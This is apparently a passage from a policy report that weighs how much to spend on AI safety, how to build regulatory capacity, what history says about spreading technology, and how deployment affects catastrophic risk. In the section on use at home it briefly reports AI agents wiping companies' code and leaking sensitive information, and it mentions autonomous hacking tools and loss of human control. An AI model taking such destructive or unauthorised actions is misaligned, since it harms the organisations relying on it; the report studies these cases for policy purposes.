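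How close people already are to maximum welfare depends on a less visible assumption. The model sets welfare at zero when consumption is at subsistence level, and the published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, apparently because consumption is measured in dollars a year and subsistence is set at one dollar. At a coefficient of 1.5, people today would then already have more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible welfare. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence instead, the same formula would allow a risk of about 6 per cent. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust, and they varied growth, patience and risk aversion widely, but the 0.28 per cent figure is much more sensitive to the subsistence assumption than that suggests.

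The estimates of how much consumption the planner would give up are more robust. With a coefficient of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year forever to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. Changing the subsistence level in the same way lowers this figure only to about 77 per cent. Even when the risks of immediate and later extinction are each 1 per cent, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent a year.

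Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on safety research, and cite an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. That figure is old, and the conclusion also depends on how much the research would reduce the risk, which their model leaves out. They calculate only the value of removing the risk entirely, and no one is proposing research that would do that. Research that barely reduces the risk might not be worth funding, even if removing the risk entirely would be worth almost any price.

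### What the spending would buy

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives a formula for the share of GDP to spend. That share, divided by the share left for consumption, equals the effectiveness of spending times the size of the risk times the value of a life in years of average consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. American agencies value a life at $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1 per cent risk, the formula gives spending of about 1.8 per cent of GDP. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

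A fuller version of the model assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending could remove up to half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the best level of spending averages more than 8 per cent, and in most of them it is at least 1 per cent a year. In an earlier draft, Jones changed one assumption at a time, and the best level never fell below 5 per cent. It can be zero, however, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. None of these estimates counts the benefit to future generations.

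These figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending an entire year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Optimal spending in the March 2025 version still totals more than one and a half years' GDP, apparently because its equation counts ten years of reduced consumption as one. If so, the results apply to risks ten times as large, so spending 15.8 per cent of GDP would be right for a 10 per cent risk and 8.3 per cent for a 5 per cent risk. In the survey that Jones cites, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Jones's conclusion therefore still holds for someone who accepts those estimates, but at a 1 per cent risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is zero.

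The same correction reduces the simpler 1.8 per cent estimate to about 0.2 per cent of GDP, which for the United States is still more than $50 billion a year. The two estimates differ because the simple formula treats the first dollars as extremely productive, while the fuller model treats them as only somewhat more productive than later ones. The simple formula is probably more accurate for a small field whose best projects lack money. That supports a rapid increase from a low base, but it supports spending several per cent of GDP much less strongly, especially since the model assumes that a field could absorb the money immediately.

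### Who gives up the chips

Safety research at a frontier company uses computing power that the company could otherwise use to serve customers or build stronger models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this choice over the 18 months between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a company moving at full speed puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. Catastrophe in the model means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

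Most of the important inputs are judgements. Gan takes the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project, and uses 25 per cent as a lower case. Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75 per cent to 40, which makes safety research quite productive. In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later system by the same proportion.

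A regulator then allows safety research to reduce the AI services customers receive over the period by 11.5 per cent, or about two months' worth. If the safety share rises to a constant 14.8 per cent, the assumed probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent, or to 51 per cent if the company spends the same budget early. In the lower-probability case, early spending reduces the probability from 25 to 14 per cent. These reductions depend on the assumed scenario, so they are not estimates of what safety research would achieve in practice.

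In the early-spending plan, safety research starts with more than a third of the computing power and falls back to 5 per cent by the halfway point. Knowledge gained at the start protects every later stage. Customers also lose less at the start, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with. The case for spending early weakens if researchers learn much more from advanced systems than from early ones. In Gan's baseline, shifting the balance towards later spending could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period.

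Whether the chips for safety research should come from customers or capability research depends mostly on how customers could use the chips once capability research no longer needs them. Taking chips from capability research delays both better models and the day when those chips are free to serve customers. If customers could use the freed chips immediately, the delay is a large loss, and customers should give up the chips for safety. If they could not, capability research should give up some chips as well. Under the baseline assumptions, the dividing line is where customers end up with 63.5 per cent of computing power.

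The answer also changes when a company devotes more than about 64 per cent of its computing power to research. Slowing capability research is then the better choice, however many chips customers could use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so the research share could still be below 64 per cent. A regulator willing to sacrifice more services should also slow capability research, because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the one before.

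### Promises made before anyone knows how well safety research works

All of these results depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that nevertheless wants to promise both that the monthly danger will stay within a cap and that no new capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival does not take the lead. Without safety research, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the cap. At the productivity Gan assumes, a company using all its chips for safety research would need at least 17.2 months to reduce the danger to the cap. Development may take up to 30 months in total, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

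One way to keep them is to learn first and develop later. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for a while, then follows its original development path. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the rest for safety. If the research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two.

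If safety research is as productive as assumed, the cheapest such plan needs only 7.5 months of initial learning and costs customers 4.1 per cent. A regulator that knew the productivity could therefore make a firm promise at a much lower cost. To measure it, researchers would have to estimate how much a particular piece of work reduces the danger from later models, including models that do not yet exist. Publications and test scores do not measure this.

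A regulator may have to commit before anyone can do this. Gan also looks for a fixed rule for dividing chips that minimises the largest regret across 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety research does not advance capability, the fixed rule is always within 0.3 percentage points of the rule that would be best if the truth were known. Changing the productivity of safety research hardly changes which feasible rule is best, even though it greatly changes how much danger remains.

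A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen rule leaves a 99 per cent probability of catastrophe under the higher-risk assumption. Its regret is low because the other rules in the comparison do about as badly. The model also covers only one company, treats the rival as a fixed deadline, and assumes the regulator can monitor and control every chip.

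### When safety work also speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can reduce harmful responses and make the product more useful. This overlap is part of the reason to fund safety research even if AI remains a tool, because companies and their customers would still gain from reliability. But the overlap can be a drawback if the work brings a dangerous transformation closer.

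If the programme in the worked example raises the probability of transformation by one percentage point, the threshold for starting now rises from 14 to 27 per cent. If the research also yields 6 points in a plateau, the same increase raises the threshold from 6 to 20 per cent. These figures count only the losses from transformation, so they exaggerate the drawback for anyone who also expects large benefits. Even so, speeding up AI slightly can cancel much of the benefit of safety research.

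In Gan's model, the overlap causes a different problem. Transformation comes regardless, so safety work that also advances capability reduces the delay and the loss to customers. A regulator who had known this could have chosen more safety research. In the main case, where freed chips can serve customers at once, the fixed rule can leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed choice would. Knowing in advance whether the overlap exists would eliminate this regret, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

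A government that is confident transformative AI is near can welcome some safety research that also speeds up AI, since that work recovers part of its cost. A government that is unsure should first fund work that does little to speed up AI, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, detecting deception and securing models against theft, because companies have commercial reasons to fund the rest.

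Sorting projects this way will be hard. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing, but the estimate covers one week in 2026 and relies on labels that staff applied as best they could. The company plans its computing as a single pool. If a regulator required a minimum share for safety, companies would have an incentive to relabel capability work as safety work, so someone with technical knowledge would need to check the labels.

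### A state that is ready to regulate

The standing team in the worked example is a small version of what Winter and Bullock want from the whole state. Their strategy, "radical optionality", assumes that transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that a technology with such large military and civilian uses will need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

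They do not defend the first assumption, though even many sceptical forecasts are compatible with it. The fourth matters most for timing, since a government that could build what it needed in three months would do better to wait. Their main evidence for it is that the American government and the European Union already struggle to hire, because private companies can pay many times a public salary and official recruitment is slow. In the podcast discussion *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) also treat hiring as central to whether an American evaluation agency could do its job.

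| Measure | What the government gains | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to an agency, and published safety policies | Early knowledge of risks, and practice in handling it | Some staff time; possible leaks of trade secrets |
| Independent audits | A check that companies follow their own policies | More burdensome than reporting |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Warnings of dangers that break no law | Some frivolous lawsuits |
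| Public and independent evaluation of models | Evidence of dangerous capabilities | Needs access to models and scarce staff |
| Security standards | Less risk that a rival steals a model | Voluntary, except as a condition of public contracts and grants |
| A reserve of outside experts | Extra staff in an emergency | Possible conflicts of interest |

Winter and Bullock also want laws that agencies can update. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading system. An agency could have revised the definition of a covered model, but the legislature would have needed a new bill. For a similar reason, they oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has passed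 a replacement. Only 27 federal bills became law in 2023, so a replacement might take years.

Most of these measures would be useful even if AI remained a tool, because ordinary AI also causes fraud, accidents and security failures. Winter and Bullock are too pessimistic when they accept that most of their programme would be redundant if progress levelled off.

### Does a 95 per cent chance of waste matter?

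Winter and Bullock accept a 95 per cent chance of waste because they think the cost would still be justified "a thousand times over" in expectation. For a $1 billion programme, the other 5 per cent would have to produce a benefit worth $20 trillion, about two-thirds of a year's American GDP. They ask only for "some positive impact", which may be worth far less.

A safety programme can be worth funding even if it will probably achieve nothing. Suppose a $1 billion evaluation programme has a 5 per cent chance of lowering the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. If that catastrophe would kill 1 per cent of Americans, the programme's expected benefit at $10 million a life is about $1.7 billion. If it would kill all of them, the expected benefit is about $170 billion. The benefit exceeds the cost in both cases, but in the milder case it would not if the reduction in risk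 were half as large.

Their argument also leaves out what else the same resources could do. They would spend effort and political capital as freely as money, but even if money is plentiful, the other two are not. An expert who joins a government agency may be leaving a company's safety team. A minister who spends a year passing a reporting law has less time for one on model security. A government therefore has to rank these measures, and a test that nearly all of them pass does not help it do so.

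A measure can also backfire. A central store of secret information about advanced models would be a valuable target for spies, and a single breach could do more damage than many useless programmes. Winter and Bullock exclude measures that seem likely to do more harm than good, but their argument then depends mostly on judging correctly which measures those are. Their reasoning is strongest for spending that a government can stop without much damage, such as training staff or building test facilities.

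### Stronger agencies and their dangers

An agency with new staff and powers may look for reasons to use them, and Bullock (2026) accepts that nobody can rule this out. The reply is that AI companies may also be better off with a competent regulator, which could choose a narrow rule if the public suddenly demanded action.

Winter and Bullock add that their measures mostly provide information, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. This answer is convincing for a testing laboratory but less so for reporting duties, which can grow each year without anyone deciding to regulate more heavily. A legislature could make those duties lapse after a few years unless it votes to renew them, and give the expert staff longer-term funding. That would limit mission creep without forcing the agency to rebuild its team after every review.

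Political supervision also offers less protection if the politicians are the danger. A government that controlled very capable AI could use it to entrench itself or punish opponents. Winter and Bullock therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their programme, although such powers might be useful against a rogue system or a biological attack. They point to the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company over a contract. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

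Much of the programme would add little to a government's power over its citizens. Skill in testing models for dangerous behaviour, for example, seems unlikely to help a president stay in office unlawfully. But detailed private knowledge of what companies can build could show an abusive government which companies to seize or threaten. Independent auditors and published findings reduce this danger by ensuring that people outside the executive have this knowledge too.

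Political independence is becoming harder to secure in the United States. A reader commenting on Bullock's article points out that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will under a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026. The commission has been an important technology regulator, and the reader argues that the change will make it hard to keep expert staff. A country in this position has more reason to spread expertise among universities, independent evaluators and allied governments.

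### Weak political will and the interests of industry

Capacity is of little use if politicians will not pay for it or act on its warnings. Winter and Bullock do not answer this objection directly, but they argue that their measures are more realistic than a treaty or a moratorium, and cite the transparency laws that California and New York have passed. Their other examples are less encouraging. The Biden administration proposed that the most advanced AI developers report regularly on their safety tests and security. About five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. None of them opposed the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. A Senate bill to create a federal evaluation programme had no serious chance of passing, although almost nobody publicly opposed more testing.

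These failures suggest that low cost does not guarantee support. They also weaken the case for preparing now and regulating later, because a legislature that will not fund an agency may not act quickly in a crisis. Winter and Bullock mention one remedy, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Legislators would have to choose the event carefully, but they could settle the terms while the danger still seemed remote and the costs uncertain.

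Critics could also say that the strategy suits AI companies too well. It delays costly rules and begins with measures that leading companies already accept or have asked for. Winter and Bullock do not reply to this directly, but two of their arguments are relevant. They argue that people who want stricter rules can support these measures and keep campaigning for more. They also argue that some public authority will be necessary because companies cannot regulate themselves adequately, since they have duties to shareholders and no power to make a reckless competitor comply.

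Both arguments are sound, but the strategy still leaves out protections that would be expensive for companies, most clearly in model security. A theft could give a rival state everything a company has built, yet the proposed standards are voluntary for any company that does not need public contracts or grants. In Gan's model, extra safety uses chips that would otherwise have served customers or built stronger models, so the industry or its customers must give something up. It makes sense to delay such measures if transformation is unlikely. As the probability rises, a government that adopts only measures that burden nobody will forgo some of the most valuable ones.

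## The historical record: what nations gained by spreading a technology

A government that wants to keep up with its rivals has to decide how to divide its spending between spreading AI at home and having the best models. The choice depends on whether wide use of a technology adds more to national power than inventing it does. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide use adds more. His book is the fullest historical case for a diffusion-first strategy.

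### Ding's theory

Ding writes about general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in most of the economy and make other inventions more valuable. According to the older "leading sector" theory, a country rises by dominating the most important new industries of its time. Ding thinks the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that uses it in the most industries, even if someone else invented it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) calls the ability to invent new technologies innovation capacity and the ability to spread them through the economy diffusion capacity.

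*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, summarises the cases. In the First Industrial Revolution, British associations trained a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, who spread mechanised production to many trades. This case gives little reason to prefer one of the two theories over the other, because Britain also led the world in textiles and steam engines.

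The Second Industrial Revolution is a better test. Germany had the top chemists and the leading chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing, and notes that American firms also applied basic chemical processes in many industries.

Japan is the most useful case because leading-sector theory clearly predicted that it would overtake the United States, and it did not. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's, with GDP per person at about 85 per cent. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, including services, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s.

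Ding explains each case by the breadth of engineering skill. In this account, a country needs thousands of competent engineers who can fit the technology to a brewery or a bank more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. British mechanics' institutes taught this kind of skill in evening lectures, and American universities later taught it in computer science degrees. Ding also examined how software-engineering education related to the spread of computers across a larger group of countries. That comparison tests the theory's link between skills and adoption, but not whether adoption makes a country a great power.

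Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, measures China's capacity to innovate separately from its capacity to spread new technology. China looks strong on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but much weaker on software-engineering training, ordinary businesses' use of digital technology and the overall absorption of information technology. Ding concluded that the United States was better placed to spread AI. However, a gap at one date does not show which country is adopting faster, and richer countries usually start ahead on such measures. In a Sinica podcast interview, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion*, Ding discussed whether China's technology companies and its enthusiasm for open source were closing the gap.

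### Few cases, chosen in hindsight

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample. If diffusion were unrelated to national power and the better diffuser came out ahead half the time by luck, it would come out ahead in all three cases one time in eight. Ding also knew which countries had come out ahead before he looked for the technologies that explained it.

Other explanations fit the same cases. David Kang, one of the reviewers, argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because its population was too small. Ding replies that power depends on both the size and the efficiency of an economy, so by this measure Japan's challenge was real. Kang's other argument is harder to answer. He attributes Japan's growth of less than 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019 to an unwillingness to reform. A country that avoids reform may well adopt computers slowly too, in which case slow diffusion would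 be more a result of Japan's economic problems than their cause.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is of little use to a government that cannot identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding points to work by Sergio Petralia, who counts how many different classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. This can show early how broadly a technology applies, but choosing which past technologies to count remains a problem. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that economists have listed everything from waterwheels to lasers as general-purpose technologies, and worry that the concept is "getting out of hand". With a list that long, a historian can probably find some technology that the winning country spread well.

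The timing of American productivity growth also does not fit the theory neatly. In his summary, Drezner places the burst of productivity from machine tools in the late nineteenth century, but David and Wright found that American manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919. Both can be right if the burst came before those decades, or if British productivity was growing even more slowly.

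### Why electricity took forty years

Electricity is the best-documented example of how long diffusion takes. Generating stations were running in New York and London by the early 1880s, yet electricity supplied less than 10 per cent of the power in American factories in 1900. That share had passed half by 1919 and reached almost 80 per cent by 1930, when only a tenth of farms had electricity.

The gains were slow to arrive but then grew quickly. Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by more than 5 per cent a year. This growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 industry groups that David and Wright examined, so the cause was probably something that affected factories in general.

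Before electrification, a steam engine or waterwheel drove all the machines in a factory through a system of shafts and belts. Many owners just added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts. This could save some energy, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs. The larger savings came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, and stop one section without stopping the rest. Moving materials had taken up more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

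Owners with serviceable plants had little reason to scrap them, so most waited until the investment boom of the 1920s. It also helped that regional utilities cut the real price of electricity and that the end of mass immigration from Europe made labour scarce. Relative to other prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave owners a strong reason to save labour. David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation of the surge.

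*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) provides rare evidence from individual factories, using reports that North Carolina manufacturers filed between 1905 and 1926. The share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent in that time. Damron followed 714 mills and compared each one before and after it electrified, which controls for any lasting advantage a well-run mill already had. Output per worker rose by 10 per cent relative to mills that did not electrify, and output per unit of all measured inputs rose by 9 per cent. Mills that went fully electric were more productive than those that kept some steam or water power. Wages rose by about 4 per cent for the best-paid workers and did not change for the lowest-paid.

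These gains are too small to explain the productivity growth of the 1920s on their own. If 9 per cent were typical, moving another 30 per cent of factory power to electricity would have raised manufacturing productivity by about 3 per cent over the decade. It rose by 76 per cent, and economists who have broken down that growth attribute a quarter to a half of it to electricity. New factories may account for much of the difference, since Damron's before-and-after comparison leaves out the benefit of designing a plant around electricity from the start. Economists may also have credited electricity with gains that had other causes. Forecasts of AI's effects based on those of electricity therefore start from an uncertain estimate.

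### The same delays with AI

American factories that adopted AI before chatbots existed similarly became less productive at first and more productive later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because of its shape on a graph. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 that they collected with the Census Bureau. In the early phase, unfinished goods piled up, and managers bought robots and cut staff. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes are hardest for established firms.

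The later gains are averages for early adopters that got through the initial losses, so they probably overstate what a new adopter should expect. The J-curve also makes disappointing productivity figures hard to interpret, because a promising technology and a useless one can both begin with losses. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that only 22.8 per cent of plants used any AI in 2021, and most of those used little. Managers most often cited cost or the lack of a suitable use as the reason. Already productive plants were no more likely than others to use AI.

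Narayanan and Kapoor expect such delays to continue however quickly the models improve. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they separate the invention of a method, its development into products and the spread of those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Safety is one of the limits. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods because complex models are harder to test and understand.

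A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the danger of moving faster. The tool had seemed accurate in tests by its maker, the software company Epic, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the doctor had usually recognised the problem.

The other limit is organisational. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, so developers have to learn how each workplace operates, and firms are often reluctant to share the data that would help. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as the cars became safer. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, adds the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists because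 AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

This evidence is strongest for medicine, courts and transport, where errors can cause serious harm and regulators are watching. A marketing department has fewer reasons to delay adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that habits and workflows change slowly there too, but they have less evidence for this.

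### What pays in a tool-AI world

In a tool-AI world, a country can build the most advanced AI and gain little from it. The leading company earns profits, but national productivity depends on how many people use AI well, and firms in other countries can usually buy the same product. The 2024 survey that found AI in use for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of American work hours estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies a gain of about 25 per cent for each assisted hour. With AI in use for 3.5 per cent of hours, a better model that doubled the gain per hour would bring the total gain in national productivity to 1.75 per cent. Using the existing model for 20 per cent of hours would bring it to 5 per cent if the extra hours benefited as much, though they might benefit less because people probably began with the tasks that suited AI best.

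The obstacles to electrification suggest where public money could help. Damron found that water-powered mills, whose owners had sunk money into dams and wheels, were slower to switch to electricity than steam-powered mills. Factories owned by corporations were more likely to have electricity than those owned by individuals, mostly because they had more capital. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to have it, but those farther away were not.

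| Obstacle to electrification | Likely equivalent for AI | Policy that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Plant built for water or steam | Paper records, old software, fixed routines | Digitising records and opening public data |
| Too little capital | Installation costs and early losses | Loans or advice for small firms |
| No power line nearby | Too little electricity or computing power | Faster permits for grids and data centres |
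| Too few people able to redesign the factory | Too few people able to fit AI to the work | Broad technical training and AI literacy |

Several of these policies appear on Narayanan's list. Regulation can speed or slow adoption. A hospital may buy AI sooner if it knows what tests the product must pass and who is liable for mistakes, but a long approval process could keep a useful product out of the hospital. Narayanan describes the government's task as a balance between hasty adoption and "runaway bureaucracy".

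Diffusion policies are politically weak because their benefits are spread over many firms, none of which gains enough to lobby hard for them, whereas a subsidy for a leading AI company has an obvious beneficiary. Drezner adds that the rewards may arrive decades later, after the minister responsible has left office. Ding replies by citing the training programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act as evidence that legislatures can plan this far ahead, provided the government carries the programmes out.

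Ding also thinks American officials worry too much about advanced technology leaking to China, and advises them not to turn away Chinese students who would add to America's engineering talent. This makes sense if AI remains a tool. But Wei and Solingen, two other reviewers, ask what happens to a country that depends on foreign platforms. A government that spreads an imported AI system through its hospitals gains productivity, but it also gives the supplier's government a way to pressure it.

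### Would transformative AI spread the same way?

Ding's mechanism depends on many engineers adapting a technology to each use, such as redesigning factories for electricity. Advanced AI might be able to do this work itself, which is the most serious reason to doubt that his history applies to transformative AI. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it may replace workers quickly and drive its own spread. Ding does not address this question in his reply.

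Better engineers might have made conversion cheaper for the North Carolina mills, but they could not have supplied the capital or extended the power lines overnight. Similarly, AI that replaced workers would still need electricity, chips, access to records and someone willing to accept liability for its mistakes. Those needs would slow its spread through hospitals and factories much more than they would slow AI research or hacking, where the work is digital.

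Some earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools, and computers to design faster computers, and neither led to sudden economic change. In both cases, though, people still did most of the thinking, so the number of people limited the pace of improvement. If AI removes that limit, the historical cases offer little guidance.

Transformative AI could also spread without existing firms changing. Much of the benefit of electricity went to factories designed for it, and new companies designed around AI could likewise take business from older ones. These new companies would avoid most of the reorganisation that slows established firms. They would still need customers, licences and often buildings, so AI would spread fastest this way in services that people buy online.

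The rapid adoption of chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached only 20 per cent in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers cost much more and that most people used chatbots only lightly. The comparison predates AI agents that can complete long tasks alone, so it may now greatly understate use. However, Furman's figures still show no clear gain in productivity.

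Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which diffusion through the economy did not matter. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union, and the bomb's military value did not depend on how many American factories used nuclear power. Ding (2023) acknowledged this kind of limit in testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, saying that his theory concerned economic competition and had less bearing on the other ways AI could affect national security. If one AI system could disable a rival's networks, a country would need to have that system and protect it, regardless of what AI its small businesses used.

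Being first with the bomb did not bring the United States lasting dominance, however. The Soviet Union, with a much smaller economy, ended the American monopoly after four years. A lead in AI could be even shorter if rivals can steal or copy a model. It could also last longer if the leader's AI speeds up further AI research while the rival's does not, a feedback that nuclear weapons lacked.

If AI proves transformative, a frontier-first strategy therefore merits more security spending than Ding's cases suggest, but adoption would still matter for growth. If AI did most skilled work, a country's effective workforce would depend on its computing power and its access to the best models, and engineering degrees would matter less. A student who begins a four-year software degree in 2027 will graduate after the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human AI researchers, but nine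 years before Erdil's median date for full automation. A government unsure which forecast to believe could spend more of its training budget on short courses for people who already have jobs, since these can pay for themselves before either date.

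## Evidence from deployed AI: does wide use raise or lower catastrophic risk?

Wide use of AI can make a country richer and also more exposed to catastrophe. The effect on risk depends on what kind of AI spreads and who receives it. AI spreads through four main channels: domestic use by businesses and households, use in the armed forces and critical infrastructure, export to other countries, and open-weight release. A government can encourage some of these while restricting others.

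No AI system has yet caused catastrophic harm, so the evidence consists of accidents, near misses and tests. Most of it concerns hacking, which evaluators can test safely on simulated networks. Much less is public about biological weapons, and there is almost no evidence about a lasting loss of control over AI.

### Use at home

Businesses have already had many small accidents with AI. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) lists agents that wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information and disrupted online services. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, almost a quarter were using agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. So far the harm has been fairly modest, and most of it has fallen on the organisations that caused the accidents.

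These accidents can lower risk later, because people learn where AI fails while little is at stake. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a few turns, so their tests missed the fault. Gans modelled this kind of learning from use. Wide use also means that banks and hospitals have staff who know how the systems go wrong, and a government would need such people in an emergency.

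However, a record of small accidents is weak evidence about the chance of a large one. Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI agent that has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, ten firms will have a bad failure each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that 100 firms fail in the same year is practically zero. But if all the firms use the same model and a single flaw causes the failures, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The average is still ten a year, but most years would have no failures at all.

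Jackson makes a related argument based on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow called some accidents "normal", meaning that no safety device can rule them out. They occur in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and they spread when events move too fast for anyone to isolate the failed part. Companies are adding AI agents to systems that already fit this description. The CrowdStrike incident, in which one software firm's error disrupted its customers, spread in the same way, though it did not involve AI.

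Dependence on AI makes these failures harder to stop. A firm that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work cannot simply turn off its agents, and a minister will hesitate to order a shutdown that closes thousands of such firms. Wide adoption also speeds up development, because customers pay for the next generation of models. The American government cannot ignore this effect, but a small country's government can, because customers there hardly affect what frontier companies earn.

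### Infrastructure and the armed forces

Power grids and communication networks connect nearly everything else, so they are the most likely route for an AI accident to spread from one firm to a whole society. Jackson recommends limiting how quickly agents can act on these networks, distinguishing their traffic from other traffic, and keeping manual or older systems working. Keeping those systems is expensive, because much of the saving from AI comes from getting rid of them.

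Financial regulators set a precedent after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, by introducing circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. But a stock exchange, unlike a power grid, can close for an hour without much harm. Jackson also warns that emergency services might not know which system to turn off. A data centre may run programs for many customers at once, and its operator may struggle to tell whose AI is causing the trouble. Without preparation, the only quick option could be to cut off the whole building, including other services that people need.

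Armed forces publish little about how their AI systems fail, so judgements about military use rest mostly on reasoning about how the systems would work. AI can help defenders notice an intrusion or a missile launch sooner. It can also leave commanders less time to catch a false alarm, especially if an adversary relies on equally fast systems. The argument for using AI in network defence is therefore stronger than that for using it in decisions to attack.

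A state cannot avoid the danger by refusing to use AI. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, concludes that the United States should accelerate both attack and defence, which would bring the company business. The advice on defence still seems sound, since an agency needs good defences whatever software it uses.

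### Export

A country can export AI by selling chips or by selling access to models that its companies host. Hosted access is easier to take back. The company can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, whereas a buyer that has the chips can run whatever it likes on them.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Exporting chips would spread computing power more evenly, which could reduce the danger of one government or company using AI to dominate the rest. But it could also increase the number of places where someone could steal a model or train a dangerous one, so it matters a great deal who buys the chips.

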